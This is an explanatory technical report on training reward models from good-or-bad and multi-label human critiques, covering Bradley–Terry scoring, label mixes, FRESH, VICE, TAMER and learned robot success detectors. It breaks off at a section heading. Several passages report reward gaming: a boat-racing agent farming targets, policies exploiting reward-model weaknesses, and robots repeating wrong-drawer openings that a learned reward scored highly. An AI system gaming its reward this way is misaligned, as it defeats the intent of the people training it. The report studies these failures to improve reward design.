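# Binary and multi-label human critiques as training data for reward models

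## What a critique is and how it trains a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods that train an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. A critique is one of the simplest of these judgements. Someone watches a robot try to stack a block, or reads a chatbot's answer, and gives that one attempt or answer a label such as "good", "bad", "breaks rule 4" or "3 out of 5". A separate model, called the reward model, learns to predict these labels, and its predictions then guide the training of the robot or chatbot.

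The labels take little effort to give, but they are easy to get wrong. A person may click the wrong button, misread the answer, or label the same mediocre answer "good" at one time and "bad" at another. How much these errors matter depends on how the training method uses the labels.

### The training loop

In ordinary reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment step by step. At each step it observes the current state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy, usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability. Training adjusts the policy so that the total reward over a whole run, the return, comes out as high as possible on average. For a run $\tau$ of $H$ steps the return is

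$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h \, r(s_h, a_h)$$

where $r(s_h, a_h)$ is the reward for action $a_h$ in state $s_h$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The function $r$ is hard to write well. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes an agent that drove a boat in a race. Hitting special targets along the track earned the most reward, so the agent learned to do that instead of heading for the goal. For other tasks, nobody knows how to write the function at all. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants a funny answer.

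RLHF puts a reward model in place of the handwritten function. A reward model is a model trained on human feedback to predict a score for behaviour. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out a generic algorithm, which for critiques runs like this:

1. The current policy acts, and the system stores what it did.
2. The system picks some of the stored behaviour, often short stretches called segments, and people label it.
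3. The reward model trains on all the labels collected so far.
4. The policy trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score standing in for the reward.
5. The updated policy produces new behaviour, and the loop starts again.

Using a reward model saves a great deal of human work because people label only a small share of the behaviour and the reward model scores the rest. The agent can then keep training without waiting for annotators. But the reward model can be wrong, especially about behaviour unlike anything in its training data. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that a flexible model fitted to very little feedback will assign inaccurate rewards to inputs it has not seen. A policy keeps producing such inputs as it trains, which is a good reason for the fifth step. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the same repetition for language models,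 where the updated model and new human feedback are used to refine the reward model.

A language model fits this scheme with a little translation. The model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus whatever text the model has produced so far, and each action adds one token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of perhaps 32,000. Many methods simplify further and treat the whole response as a single action with a single score. The reward model is often itself a language model: developers remove the final layer of a pretrained one and attach a layer that outputs one number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual objective for the policy $\pi$:

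$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term is a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, typically the language model before this stage, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the policy may drift toward responses that exploit weaknesses in the reward model but are no better for the user.

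Training a reward model on critiques assumes, as Chaudhari and colleagues state, that what the user wants can be expressed as a numerical score for behaviour and that a machine-learning model can approximate that score. Better labels help only with the second assumption.

### What counts as a critique

Kaufmann and colleagues classify human feedback by six attributes, and a critique has a fixed value on four of them. It concerns one item at a time. The human observes the behaviour rather than performing it, which rules out demonstrations. The feedback is explicit, meaning that the person intends it as feedback. Someone who hits a robot's emergency stop also reveals a judgement, but only as a side effect of trying to stop the robot. Finally, the feedback is evaluative, meaning that it grades what happened rather than describing the task or showing what to do instead.

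The other two attributes can vary. One is abstraction, whether the annotator judges the raw behaviour or some feature of it, such as speed. The other is granularity, which ranges from a single action to a whole episode. An annotator who labels a whole episode can see the context, but a "bad" label doesn't identify which of several hundred actions led to it, a problem called credit assignment. Labelling single actions nearly removes this problem but is tedious.

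Buttons, scales and tick boxes are clear cases of critique, but the category's boundaries are somewhat unclear. Kaufmann and colleagues include a system that reads judgements from brain signals, though it is odd to call a brain signal explicit. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also count a robot that learns from its trainer's facial expressions.

Critiques resemble an older, more demanding method in which a person acts as the reward function and types in a reward at every step. Kaufmann and colleagues argue that this is usually impractical because it takes enormous effort, the agent has to wait for each number, and people find it hard to give numbers consistently. Critiques ease all three problems because annotators label only a sample, work at their own pace, and can use plain words such as "good", leaving the system's designers to convert them into numbers.

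Live feedback lies between the two. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, a trainer watches the agent and sends reward signals as it acts, but the agent fits a model to those signals and uses the model's predictions to choose actions. Kaufmann and colleagues give such methods only a marginal place in their survey because the human has to be present throughout, while Arzate Cruz and Igarashi list several kinds of live feedback as critique. The judgement is much the same whether or not it is given live, but live feedback adds a delay, since the trainer always reacts to something that has already happened and may have meant one moment or the whole sequence before it.

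### Critiques and comparisons

RLHF most often uses comparisons rather than critiques. In a comparison, an annotator sees two behaviours and says which is better. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) say in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that comparisons are so widespread that people often take RLHF to mean only learning from preferences, even though pairwise choices are a very limited way to express a view.

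To learn from comparisons, researchers need a rule that connects scores to choices, and nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers behaviour A to behaviour B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If the two scores are equal, the probability that an annotator chooses A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the probability is about 73%, and it approaches 100% as the gap widens. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula allows for unreliable annotators because it gives the worse behaviour some chance of being chosen.

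The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 2 and 1 therefore predict the same choices as scores of 102 and 101, and no number of comparisons can distinguish the two cases. In Liu and colleagues' terms, only reward differences are identifiable. A comparison between two dreadful answers therefore records which one was preferred but not that both are dreadful. Critiquing each answer separately would have labeled both as bad.

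An annotator who critiques a single behaviour has no second behaviour to compare it with, so they must supply their own standard. Kaufmann and colleagues note that this puts a heavy burden on people to stay consistent. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of feedback for language models, calls ratings of single outputs more subjective and noisier than rankings for much the same reason. Comparisons, however, require the two behaviours to be comparable. If one robot started next to the door and the other started behind a sofa, the question of which did better may have no sensible answer, but an annotator can still say whether each one reached the door.

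### Where the word comes from

Teaching by critique is older than the term RLHF, which came into use around 2021 and at first covered only relative judgements such as comparisons. In *Learning by Demonstration with Critique from a Human Teacher* (Argall, Browning and Veloso, 2007), a teacher first demonstrated a task to a robot, then watched the robot attempt it and critiqued the attempt.

In *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice* (2010), Judah, Roy and colleagues built a system that alternated critique sessions with practice. Their agent controlled five soldiers against five enemies in Wargus, a real-time strategy game. The user could pause a battle, scroll through it, and label any action open to any soldier as good or bad, including actions the agent had not taken. The researchers chose this design because the battles were too fast for live feedback and too hard for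 users to control in a demonstration. Of the ten participants, the four whose data the researchers analysed most closely gave between 33 and 115 labels each, in hour-long sessions that included the agent's practice time. The system trained the policy without a reward model, using an objective that combined the game's own reward with a term for agreement with the user's labels.

Papers on language models also use "critique" to mean an assessment in prose. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), for example, the reward model writes an assessment of an answer, and during training it receives a higher reward for assessments that resemble those people wrote. This report calls such assessments "written critiques" to distinguish them from labels. Unlike a label, a written critique can explain what went wrong, but a person or program has to interpret it, for instance by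 turning it into labels, before it yields a number.

### Binary, multi-class and multi-label

Suppose a household robot carries a glass of water across a kitchen and sets it down on the right table. It spills some on the way and keeps well clear of the cat. An annotator watches the recording once. What goes into the dataset depends on the form:

| Kind of label | What the form asks | What the annotator records |
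|---|---|---|
| Binary | Was this good or bad? | bad |
| Multi-class | Was this good, okay or bad? | okay |
| Multi-label | Did the glass arrive? Did water spill? Did the robot keep clear of the cat? | yes; yes; yes |

A binary label has two possible values. A multi-class label is one choice from three or more mutually exclusive options. When the options run from worst to best, the label is also a rating. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes this set-up, in which people label an agent's runs "good", "okay" or "bad" and a reward model trains on the labels. The options don't have to run from worst to best. "Too slow", "about right" and "too fast" are also mutually exclusive, but the best option is in the middle.

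Multi-label annotation gives the same item several labels, each answering a different question. The answers need not be yes or no. An annotator might score an item out of five for accuracy and again for politeness, which *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* calls multi-aspect rating.

Adding a fourth option to a single question raises the number of possible records from three to four, while adding a fourth yes-or-no question to a form with three raises it from eight to sixteen. The useful information grows more slowly than this count because real answers overlap. For example, a robot that drops the glass has both failed to deliver it and spilled the water. The policy also trains on one number, so the answers have to be combined. Somebody has to decide how to weigh spilled water against a successful delivery, a decision the annotator with two buttons made implicitly.

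The literature uses the term "multi-label" inconsistently. In machine learning generally, multi-label learning means, as Judah and colleagues define it, that the system should output all the labels that belong to an item and no others. Yet Kaufmann and colleagues apply "multi-label feedback" to the method that Huang, Juan and colleagues proposed in *GAN-Based Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration and Human Evaluative Feedback* (2021), where each action gets exactly one of four exclusive values, which makes it multi-class. A separate problem is called "multiple-label learning", in which an item carries several candidate labels and only one of them is true. A multi-class model divides a total probability of one among its classes, so the probability of "good" can rise only if that of "okay" or "bad" falls, whereas a typical multi-label model estimates a separate probability for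 each label, and all of them can be high at once.

### Annotation noise

Annotation noise is the difference between the recorded label and the label that the annotator, or an ideal annotator, would give on careful reflection. Whether a label is noisy can depend on which of these two standards is used. If an annotator sincerely believes that spilled water does not matter and marks the robot "good", the label is accurate by the first standard but noisy by the second, because an ideal annotator would know that an elderly owner could slip on the wet floor. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and heterogeneous. These three properties should be kept distinct because a second look may correct an accidental click but will not resolve a difference in values.

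Researchers can't observe the considered label, so they have to estimate the noise indirectly. They often use annotator agreement, which is how often different people give the same item the same label. This is a rough measure, because annotators can agree by making the same mistake and can disagree even when each has thought carefully. Another approach is to build an assumed error rate into the learning method. Judah and colleagues included one rate for wrong "good" marks and another for wrong "bad" marks in their model of the user, but they set both to zero in their experiments, which assumes that users made no such errors.

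An obvious remedy is to add an "okay" button. With only "good" and "bad", the annotator judging the spilled glass has to round. An annotator who always calls such a run "bad" gives coarse but repeatable labels. The noise comes from cases near the border, where a small change of mood flips the label from one extreme to the other. An "okay" button moves the middling cases off that border, and a slip from "good" to "okay" is a smaller error than a slip from "good" to "bad". But annotators then have to place two borders instead of one. Researchers who collect comparisons have long used a similar remedy. Kaufmann and colleagues report that it is common to let annotators answer "equal" or "cannot compare" to reduce noise, though at least one group left out "equal" because it considered such cases too rare to matter.

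Separate questions address a different source of error. When asked "Was this good?", each annotator has to weigh the delivery against the spill, and two careful people can weigh them differently. "Did water spill?" leaves much less room for that. But every added question is another chance to make a mistake, and a tired annotator may answer the fifth by copying the fourth. Experiments are needed to find out which effect is larger. They need to test whether, with the same annotators and the same behaviour, more options or more questions bring the recorded labels closer to the considered ones, and whether the final policy behaves any better as a result.

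## Turning good-or-bad labels into a reward

When annotators can only label behaviour "good" or "bad", the reward model is a classifier that estimates the probability that an annotator would call a piece of behaviour good. The policy's reward is that probability or a number computed from it. The method is easy to set up, but most problems come from the mix of good and bad labels in the training data and from behaviour that the classifier wrongly scores as good.

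### From labels to scores

Write $x$ for the behaviour, which may be one action, a segment or a whole answer. The network computes a score $f(x)$, and the logistic function squeezes that score into a probability:

$$P(\text{good} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f(x)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a single score in place of the difference between two scores. The change gives the scale a fixed zero, at which "good" and "bad" are equally likely.

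Training minimises the cross-entropy loss. With $y = 1$ for a "good" label, $y = 0$ for a "bad" one and $p$ for the predicted probability, the loss on one label is

$$L = -y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

If the network predicts 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the label is "good" and 2.30 when it is "bad". If 90% of annotators would call this behaviour good, the average loss is lowest when the network predicts 0.9, and the same holds for any other percentage. With enough data, the network therefore learns to predict the share of "good" labels.

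The share of annotators who label a behaviour good is related to its quality but differs from it. A plain answer that almost nobody dislikes may score 0.95, higher than the 0.8 for a brilliant answer that a fifth of annotators dislike. If annotators click the wrong button one time in ten, behaviour they all approve of scores 0.9, unless the designers correct for flipped labels. Yet a little inconsistency can help. If every annotator drew the line between good and bad in the same place, barely acceptable and excellent behaviour would both score near 1, and the reward would not push the policy from one towards the other. Because annotators waver near the line, middling behaviour gets an intermediate score.

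Undoing the logistic function recovers the score, which statisticians call the log-odds:

$$f(x) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 0.9 gives $\log 9 \approx 2.20$, and a probability of 0.6 gives $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$.

The main alternative is regression. Designers code "good" as +1 and "bad" as −1, and train the network to predict this number by minimising the squared error. Its best prediction is the average label, $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability of a "good" label. This is 0.8 when $p$ is 0.9 and 0.2 when $p$ is 0.6. The average label can be computed from the log-odds and vice versa, so with unlimited data the two methods learn the same thing, but they can still produce different policies. Suppose a policy can either give answers that all have a 0.7 chance of a "good" label, or give answers of which half have a 0.99 chance and half have a 0.3 chance. The first option has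 the higher average probability, 0.70 against 0.645, and therefore the higher average regression score. The second has the higher average log-odds, 1.87 against 0.85, because log-odds climb steeply as the probability nears 1.

*Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback* (Hiranaka, Hwang et al., 2023) used regression to train a real robot arm. The robot proposed a whole skill, such as picking up a broom at a point marked on the camera image, and a person judged the proposal before the arm moved. A network learned to predict the judgement by squared error, on a scale from −1 to +1 that allowed 0, and the robot favoured the proposals with the highest predictions. It learned three long tasks, including putting together a hot dog. A version of TAMER, the older method that learns from live feedback, received the same number of labels but attached them to small arm movements,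 and never completed a task. Since the two systems differed mainly in what the person judged, the result is stronger evidence for labelling larger units than for regression. One person trained the robot twice on each task, so the sample is small.

Most of the robot's early proposals were bad, so Hiranaka and colleagues filled each training batch with equal numbers of good and bad labels to keep the bad ones from outnumbering the good. This kind of resampling is common, and it changes the reward model's scores.

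### How the mix of labels changes the reward

Bayes' rule splits the log-odds into two parts:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{good} \mid x)}{P(\text{bad} \mid x)} = \log \frac{P(x \mid \text{good})}{P(x \mid \text{bad})} + \log \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}$$

The first part measures how much more often the behaviour turns up among good examples than among bad ones. The second depends only on the mix of good and bad labels, so it is the same for every $x$. If the developers show the network each good example four times instead of once, the second part and every score grow by $\log 4 \approx 1.39$.

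| Probability of "good" | Log-odds | Regression score | Log-odds after oversampling good examples 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.8 | 3.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.2 | 1.79 |
| 0.3 | −0.85 | −0.4 | 0.54 |

For a language model that receives one score per answer, the shift is harmless. The ranking of answers stays the same, and adding 1.39 to every reward adds 1.39 to the training objective whatever the policy does, so the best policy stays the same too. (KTO and BCO, two methods for training language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, build a related good-or-bad loss into the policy's own training.)

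Oversampling can change which behavior is best for an agent that collects a score at every step and can affect how long the episode lasts. If each step has a 0.3 chance of a "good" label and scores −0.85, the agent's total is −8.5 over ten steps and about −42 over fifty, so it does best to finish quickly. After the oversampling, the same steps score 0.54 each, for totals of 5.4 and 27, so the agent does best to prolong the episode, even though no annotator has changed a label.

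In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied how a reward's sign affects episode length in imitation learning, where a classifier separates an expert's steps from the agent's. Developers turn the classifier's output $D$ into a reward in several ways. The reward $-\log(1-D)$ is never negative, which encourages the agent to stay in the episode, while $\log D$ is never positive, which encourages it to leave. The log-odds can take either sign, but early in training the classifier easily tells the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative and agents tend to end the episode early.

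Their worked example has a start state, a middle state and a goal. The expert goes straight from start to middle to goal, while another policy returns from the middle to the start once before going on to the goal. A fully trained classifier gives 0.5 to the step from start to middle, 2/3 to the step into the goal and 0 to the step back, which the expert never takes. Under $-\log(1-D)$, with natural logarithms and later rewards discounted by 1% a step, the expert's route earns about 1.78 and the detour about 2.44. The classifier gives the backward step the lowest possible score, but the formula turns that score into a reward of zero rather than a penalty, so the agent can go back and collect the first reward twice. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) makes the same point with an ideal classifier that rewards only the expert's exact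 action in each state.

The sign of the reward can by itself produce results that people credit to the labels. Kostrikov and colleagues set a classifier's output to 0.5 for everything, so that it carried no information, and trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. The agent reached about a third of the expert's score because it earned a positive reward for every step it stayed upright. To correct this, they let the classifier also score the state an agent enters when an episode ends, instead of leaving that state at zero, so that finishing has a learned value. On a simulated arm that had to reach a block quickly, the always-positive reward failed completely without this change, even with 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected method soon learned to imitate them.

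### Good-or-bad labels in Atari games

Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *FRESH*, applied binary labels to two Atari games in which the game's own score arrives too late to be of much use. In Bowling, the points for knocking down all the pins appear only at the end of the next turn. In Skiing, the count of gates passed appears only at the end of the run. Standard game-playing agents did badly at both, and the labels were there to fill the gap. The procedure runs as follows:

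1. The agent plays at random for 100 episodes, and the system sorts the recordings by score. A person watches the best ones first, slowed down if necessary.
2. At any moment the person can mark the action as good or bad, and separately mark the state of the game as good or bad. A "not sure" button covers doubtful cases, and "skip" abandons the rest of a recording.
3. Once the person has given 500 labels for Bowling, or 5,000 for Skiing, a feedback network trains on them.
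4. The agent trains on the game's score plus bonuses from the feedback network. Every 30 episodes the person labels more play, and the network trains again after each 300 new labels.

State labels use the ordinary cross-entropy loss, but action labels need a different one. Xiao and colleagues assume that each state has exactly one best action, so the network's probabilities for the available actions sum to 1. A "good" label on action $a$ gives the loss $-\log f^a(s)$, where $f^a(s)$ is the probability that $a$ is the best action in state $s$. A "bad" label gives $-\log(1 - f^a(s))$, which raises the total probability of the other actions. The assumption fails when two actions are equally good, and "good" labels on one then lower the other's probability.

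A neural network produces an output even for inputs unlike its training data, so FRESH needs a way to discard unreliable predictions. Its feedback network ends in ten branches for actions and ten for states, each trained on a different random part of the labels. FRESH uses the branches' average prediction unless they disagree by more than a set amount, in which case it adds no bonus. The chosen settings accept about 97% of the action predictions and 85% of the state predictions. FRESH measures disagreement about actions by the spread of the action numbers that the branches select, so actions 1 and 4 count as further apart than 1 and 2, although the numbering is arbitrary.

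The final reward is

$$r = r_e + 0.2\, r_a + 0.1\, r_s$$

Here $r_e$ is the game's own reward. The action bonus $r_a$ is 1 if the agent takes the action that the network confidently predicts to be best, and 0 otherwise. The state bonus $r_s$ is 1 if the agent reaches a state that the network confidently predicts to be good, and 0 otherwise. The person gave about five "bad" labels for every "good" one, yet a prediction of "bad" never reduces the reward. The bonuses can therefore only encourage the agent to linger, as in the three-state example, and agents early in training sometimes got stuck repeating themselves. Xiao and colleagues countered this with a penalty whenever two successive screens were nearly identical.

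In Bowling, the agent averaged 187 points over five runs, 21.4% more than a human expert. Double DQN, a standard algorithm without human help, had reached 70.5. In Skiing, the agent matched the expert's −4,400. These gains over unaided algorithms show that the labels carried useful information about the game. The evidence for this particular way of using the labels is weaker, because Deep TAMER, which learns from live human scores and does not use the game's points, had already reached about 180 in Bowling.

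Xiao and colleagues also tested variants of the system in Bowling. Labels on actions alone worked nearly as well as labels on both actions and states, while labels on states alone failed to produce a high score. With a single output branch, which gives no measure of disagreement, the average score fell below the human expert's and results varied widely between runs. Ten branches did better than one, five or twenty. Xiao and colleagues did not test the system without the "not sure" button, so the experiment does not show how many wrong labels the button prevented.

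### Labels for finished attempts

Many robot tasks have a clear end point. For example, a person can label a mug as on or off its coaster from one photograph, without judging the movements that led there. The obvious way to use such labels is to collect pictures of successes and failures, train a classifier on them once, and use its output as the reward while the robot practises.

This tends to fail because the policy produces images unlike those the classifier was trained on. Suppose every failure in the training set shows the mug far from the coaster. The classifier may then give a high score to any image in which the two overlap, including one where the gripper holds the mug in front of the camera. A person testing the classifier might never think of that pose, but reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highest, so the policy is likely to find the pose and then repeat it more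 often.

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, a method that keeps retraining the classifier on the policy's current behavior. The user supplies only examples of success. In each round, the policy acts, the classifier learns to tell the user's examples from the states the policy has just visited, and the policy then trains with the classifier's log-odds as its reward. If the policy finds a pose that the classifier wrongly scores as a success, that pose is labeled a failure in the next round and its score drops.

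The drawback is that every visited state counts as a failure, including real successes. As the policy improves, more of these labels are wrong, and the user's fixed set of examples has to outweigh them. Fu and colleagues used 500 examples for a simulated four-legged walker, 1,000 for a maze and 10,000 for an arm pushing a cylinder.

VICE also offers an answer to the problem of episode length. Adding up $\log p$ over an episode gives the logarithm of the probability that the goal holds at every step, which suits balancing but not reaching a place once. For the latter, Fu and colleagues compute the probability that the goal holds at least once. If $p_t$ is the probability at step $t$, the chance of success from there on is

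$$P_t = p_t + (1 - p_t)\,P_{t+1}$$

Two steps that each have a 0.5 probability of success give 0.25 under the first rule and 0.75 under the second. Under the second rule, repeating a success that is already certain adds nothing. When the researchers set the probabilities by hand, a simulated runner trained to reach a target at least once came within 0.97 of it on average, while one trained to be there at every step came within 2.01. With learned probabilities, the choice of rule made little difference.

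The choice of failure examples made much more difference. The fixed classifier learned from success examples and states visited by a random policy. With its score as the reward, the walker ended an average of 2.71 from its goal, against 0.64 with VICE, and the cylinder ended 0.25 away, against 0.09. VICE even beat the true reward, which was 1 in the goal region and 0 elsewhere and left the walker 1.61 away and the cylinder 0.17. An all-or-nothing reward gives a policy no signal until it first succeeds, whereas the score from VICE's classifier rises as the policy gets closer. In the maze, where the goal was easier to reach, the true reward did best. Each figure averages only five runs, and the walker's results varied a lot.

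### Asking about the states that look most successful

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) collect labels from a person while the robot practices. At fixed intervals, the robot shows the user one image from its recent practice, and the user labels whether it counts as a success. The system adds the labeled image to the training data, retrains the classifier, and continues practice with $\log p$ as the reward.

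The results depend heavily on which images the robot asks a person to label. Singh and colleagues had it ask about the image with the highest predicted probability of success. They found that a common rule in machine learning, asking about the cases where the classifier is least certain (near 0.5), worked poorly. They wanted to remove false successes, which are failures that the classifier scores highly. These errors matter because the policy steers toward high scores, while a wrong score for a state the robot never visits has no effect on its behavior.

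They tested four methods on a real robot arm whose only input was camera images. The arm had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and slide a book into any free slot on a shelf. For each task, the user supplied 80 images of success. The two methods that query the user made 25 queries for the mug, 50 for the cloth and 75 for the book, covering less than half a percent of the robot's steps. The robot practiced for between one and a half and four hours.

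| Method | Treats the robot's own states as failures | Asks the user | Mug | Cloth | Book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | no | no | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Questions only | no | yes | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE, adapted for real robots | yes | no | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| VICE with questions | yes | yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows isolate the effect of the answers, which took the same kind of classifier from no successes to 60% on one task and 100% on another. In the last row, only "yes" answers enter the data, as new examples of success. VICE already treats everything the robot does as a failure, so a "no" adds nothing and the system discards it. On the mug task, adding at most 25 "yes" answers raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. They may have helped by recovering real successes that VICE had been counting as failures.

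Each percentage comes from ten trials, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 75%. In simulated versions of similar tasks, with five runs per method, the methods ranked in the same order, and the combined method was clearly ahead on opening a door and picking up a ball. Singh and colleagues also smoothed the classifier by training it on blends of two images, with labels blended to match, so that its output rose gradually toward success. This improved results a great deal on those two tasks and slightly worsened them on pushing. They still consider about 50 questions per task a burden, because nothing learned about mugs carries over to books.

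### Learned success detectors since 2025

A learned yes-or-no verdict remains a standard reward in robotics. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, finds that most robot learning systems rely on a signal at the end of the task that gives little information about the earlier steps. *PAKT* (2026) describes a typical setup for four assembly tasks, including inserting a peg and a memory module. Each task has its own image classifier, and the robot receives a reward of 1 when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise.

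With a cut-off like this, the mix of labels also affects which images get a reward. Oversampling successes four to one raises a predicted probability of 0.6 to about 0.86. The ranking of images doesn't change, but an image that was at 0.6 now gets full reward instead of none.

Other recent work replaces the separate classifier for each task with a general model that takes the instruction and the video as input. *RoboJev* (2026) presents an open model that outputs a probability of success. It reached 95.2% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, on new recordings from a robot type it was trained on. On one unfamiliar set of tasks, it ranked outcomes slightly worse than the model it started from. *TOPReward* (2026) uses no success labels. It prompts a general vision-language model about the video and derives a score from the probabilities behind the answer.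 On 150 successful and 129 failed attempts, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 96.5% of the time, against 93.0% for a model trained on success labels. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) scores unfinished attempts by their chance of eventual success, so the reward falls when the robot goes wrong and rises again when it recovers.

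Training data for robot reward models contains few failures because most robot recordings show successful demonstrations. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) created failures from successful recordings by pairing a video of one task with the instruction for another, or by cutting the video off before the end. In simulation, policies learned much more slowly from a reward model trained on success-or-failure labels than from one trained on five levels of progress, although the simulator's true success signal, which is also binary, worked well. The labels came from the simulator and contained no human error, so the weakness lay in how well the model learned to predict the binary labels. Across the five-level reward models, accuracy on new recordings correlated at 0.83 with the resulting policy's performance.

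Despite that correlation, choosing the most accurate reward model can be a mistake, as *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers told a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of three and trained it on the success probability from Robometer, a general reward model for robots. Before training, the arm opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the upper one in 14.1%. Training raised correct openings by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer openings by 10.9. Training on the simulator's true success signal instead raised correct openings by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer openings almost unchanged. On a real arm, with 120 trials per condition, wrong-drawer openings rose from 8.3% to 24.2% under Robometer and to 10.0% under the true signal.

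The success rate alone showed an improvement. The reward model also looked accurate, since it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But in most failures the arm achieved very little, which made them easy to tell from successes. When the failures were all wrong-drawer attempts, successes scored higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

The penalised objective explains why both outcomes grew. Its best policy multiplies the starting probability of each attempt by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Under light training, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds the average over all attempts. Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. As a rough calculation, if every attempt earned the average reward for its kind and $\beta$ were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to about 30% of attempts,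 and wrong-drawer openings from 14% to about 23%. Wrong-drawer openings can become more common even if the classifier scores them below successes, as long as it scores them above the arm's typical attempt.

Robometer's own training recipe has the same weakness. *Robometer* (2026) sets a base reward of −1 per step to discourage slow attempts, and ends the episode once the predicted probability of success passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, Luo and colleagues found that the predicted probability passed 0.6 in 73% of real successes and in 89% of attempts that opened the wrong drawer.

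*SOLE-R1* (2026) distinguishes two ways a learned reward can fail. The reward model may score a failing robot as successful, or the reward may be too flat or noisy to learn from. The first failure dominated when general-purpose models such as GPT-5 supplied the reward, while a model trained specifically for the job more often had the second. Language models show a similar split. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers that mark a model's answers right or wrong. Random marking errors mostly slowed learning, whereas wrong passes that the model could learn to trigger sometimes stopped progress or made performance collapse, even when they were rare at first. A classifier's error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much harm its mistakes will do.

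Luo and colleagues turn their explanation into a check that a person can make before training. The starting policy makes between 120 and 512 attempts, and someone watches the videos and sorts them into success, wrong object and other failure. If the reward model's average score for wrong-object attempts exceeds its average for the attempts they could replace, training will probably make wrong-object attempts more common. The check was right in all nine studies where they ran it, and in seven they made the prediction beforehand. In one cube-stacking set-up that it flagged, training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%. In two that it cleared, they fell from 18% to zero. A single training run produces 5,040 attempts, so the check requires labelling relatively few. It does need a third label, because the wrong drawer and the idle arm would both have been marked "failure" if the only other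 choice were "success".

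## Live praise and criticism of an agent's actions

A trainer who presses plus or minus while an agent acts can't take as long as they like over each judgement, unlike someone labelling photographs, so the system has to estimate which action each press refers to. The trainer also watches the agent improve, and may criticise a move they would have praised ten minutes earlier.

### Predicting the trainer's approval

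Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe TAMER as a method for people who can judge a task but may not know how to program. It assumes that the trainer has a feedback function $H(s,a)$ in mind, the number they would give to action $a$ in state $s$. A model $\hat H$ learns to predict that number, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction:

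$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat H(s, a')$$

A TAMER agent chooses actions based on the trainer's predicted next press, without considering long-term return. The argument is that the trainer has already taken an action's later effects into account. For example, someone who sees a Tetris piece land over a gap knows that the gap will cause trouble later and can press minus immediately. The agent therefore doesn't have to trace a lost game back through hundreds of earlier moves, and learning $H$ becomes an ordinary prediction problem.

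At each time step the agent does the following:

1. It adds up any presses since the previous step to get a number $h$.
2. If $h$ is not zero, it computes the error $h - \hat H(s,a)$ for the action it has just taken and adjusts the model to shrink that error.
3. It takes the action with the highest prediction in the new state.

Silence changes nothing, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied and have stopped training.

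An agent that always takes the top-rated action still tries new ones in practice, because repeated criticism lowers the predicted rating of the current action until another overtakes it. This works as long as the trainer recognises a good action when it appears. If the trainer does not know about the best action, the agent may never try it.

Nine people trained Tetris agents with live feedback, and by the third game the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone could get Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that learns from the game's own score, to clear only about 30 lines after hundreds of games. Other programs eventually did far better than the human-trained agents, but they needed much more practice. One cleared 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games, having learned nothing in the first 500. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they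 didn't think they could improve the agent further.

### Matching a press to an action

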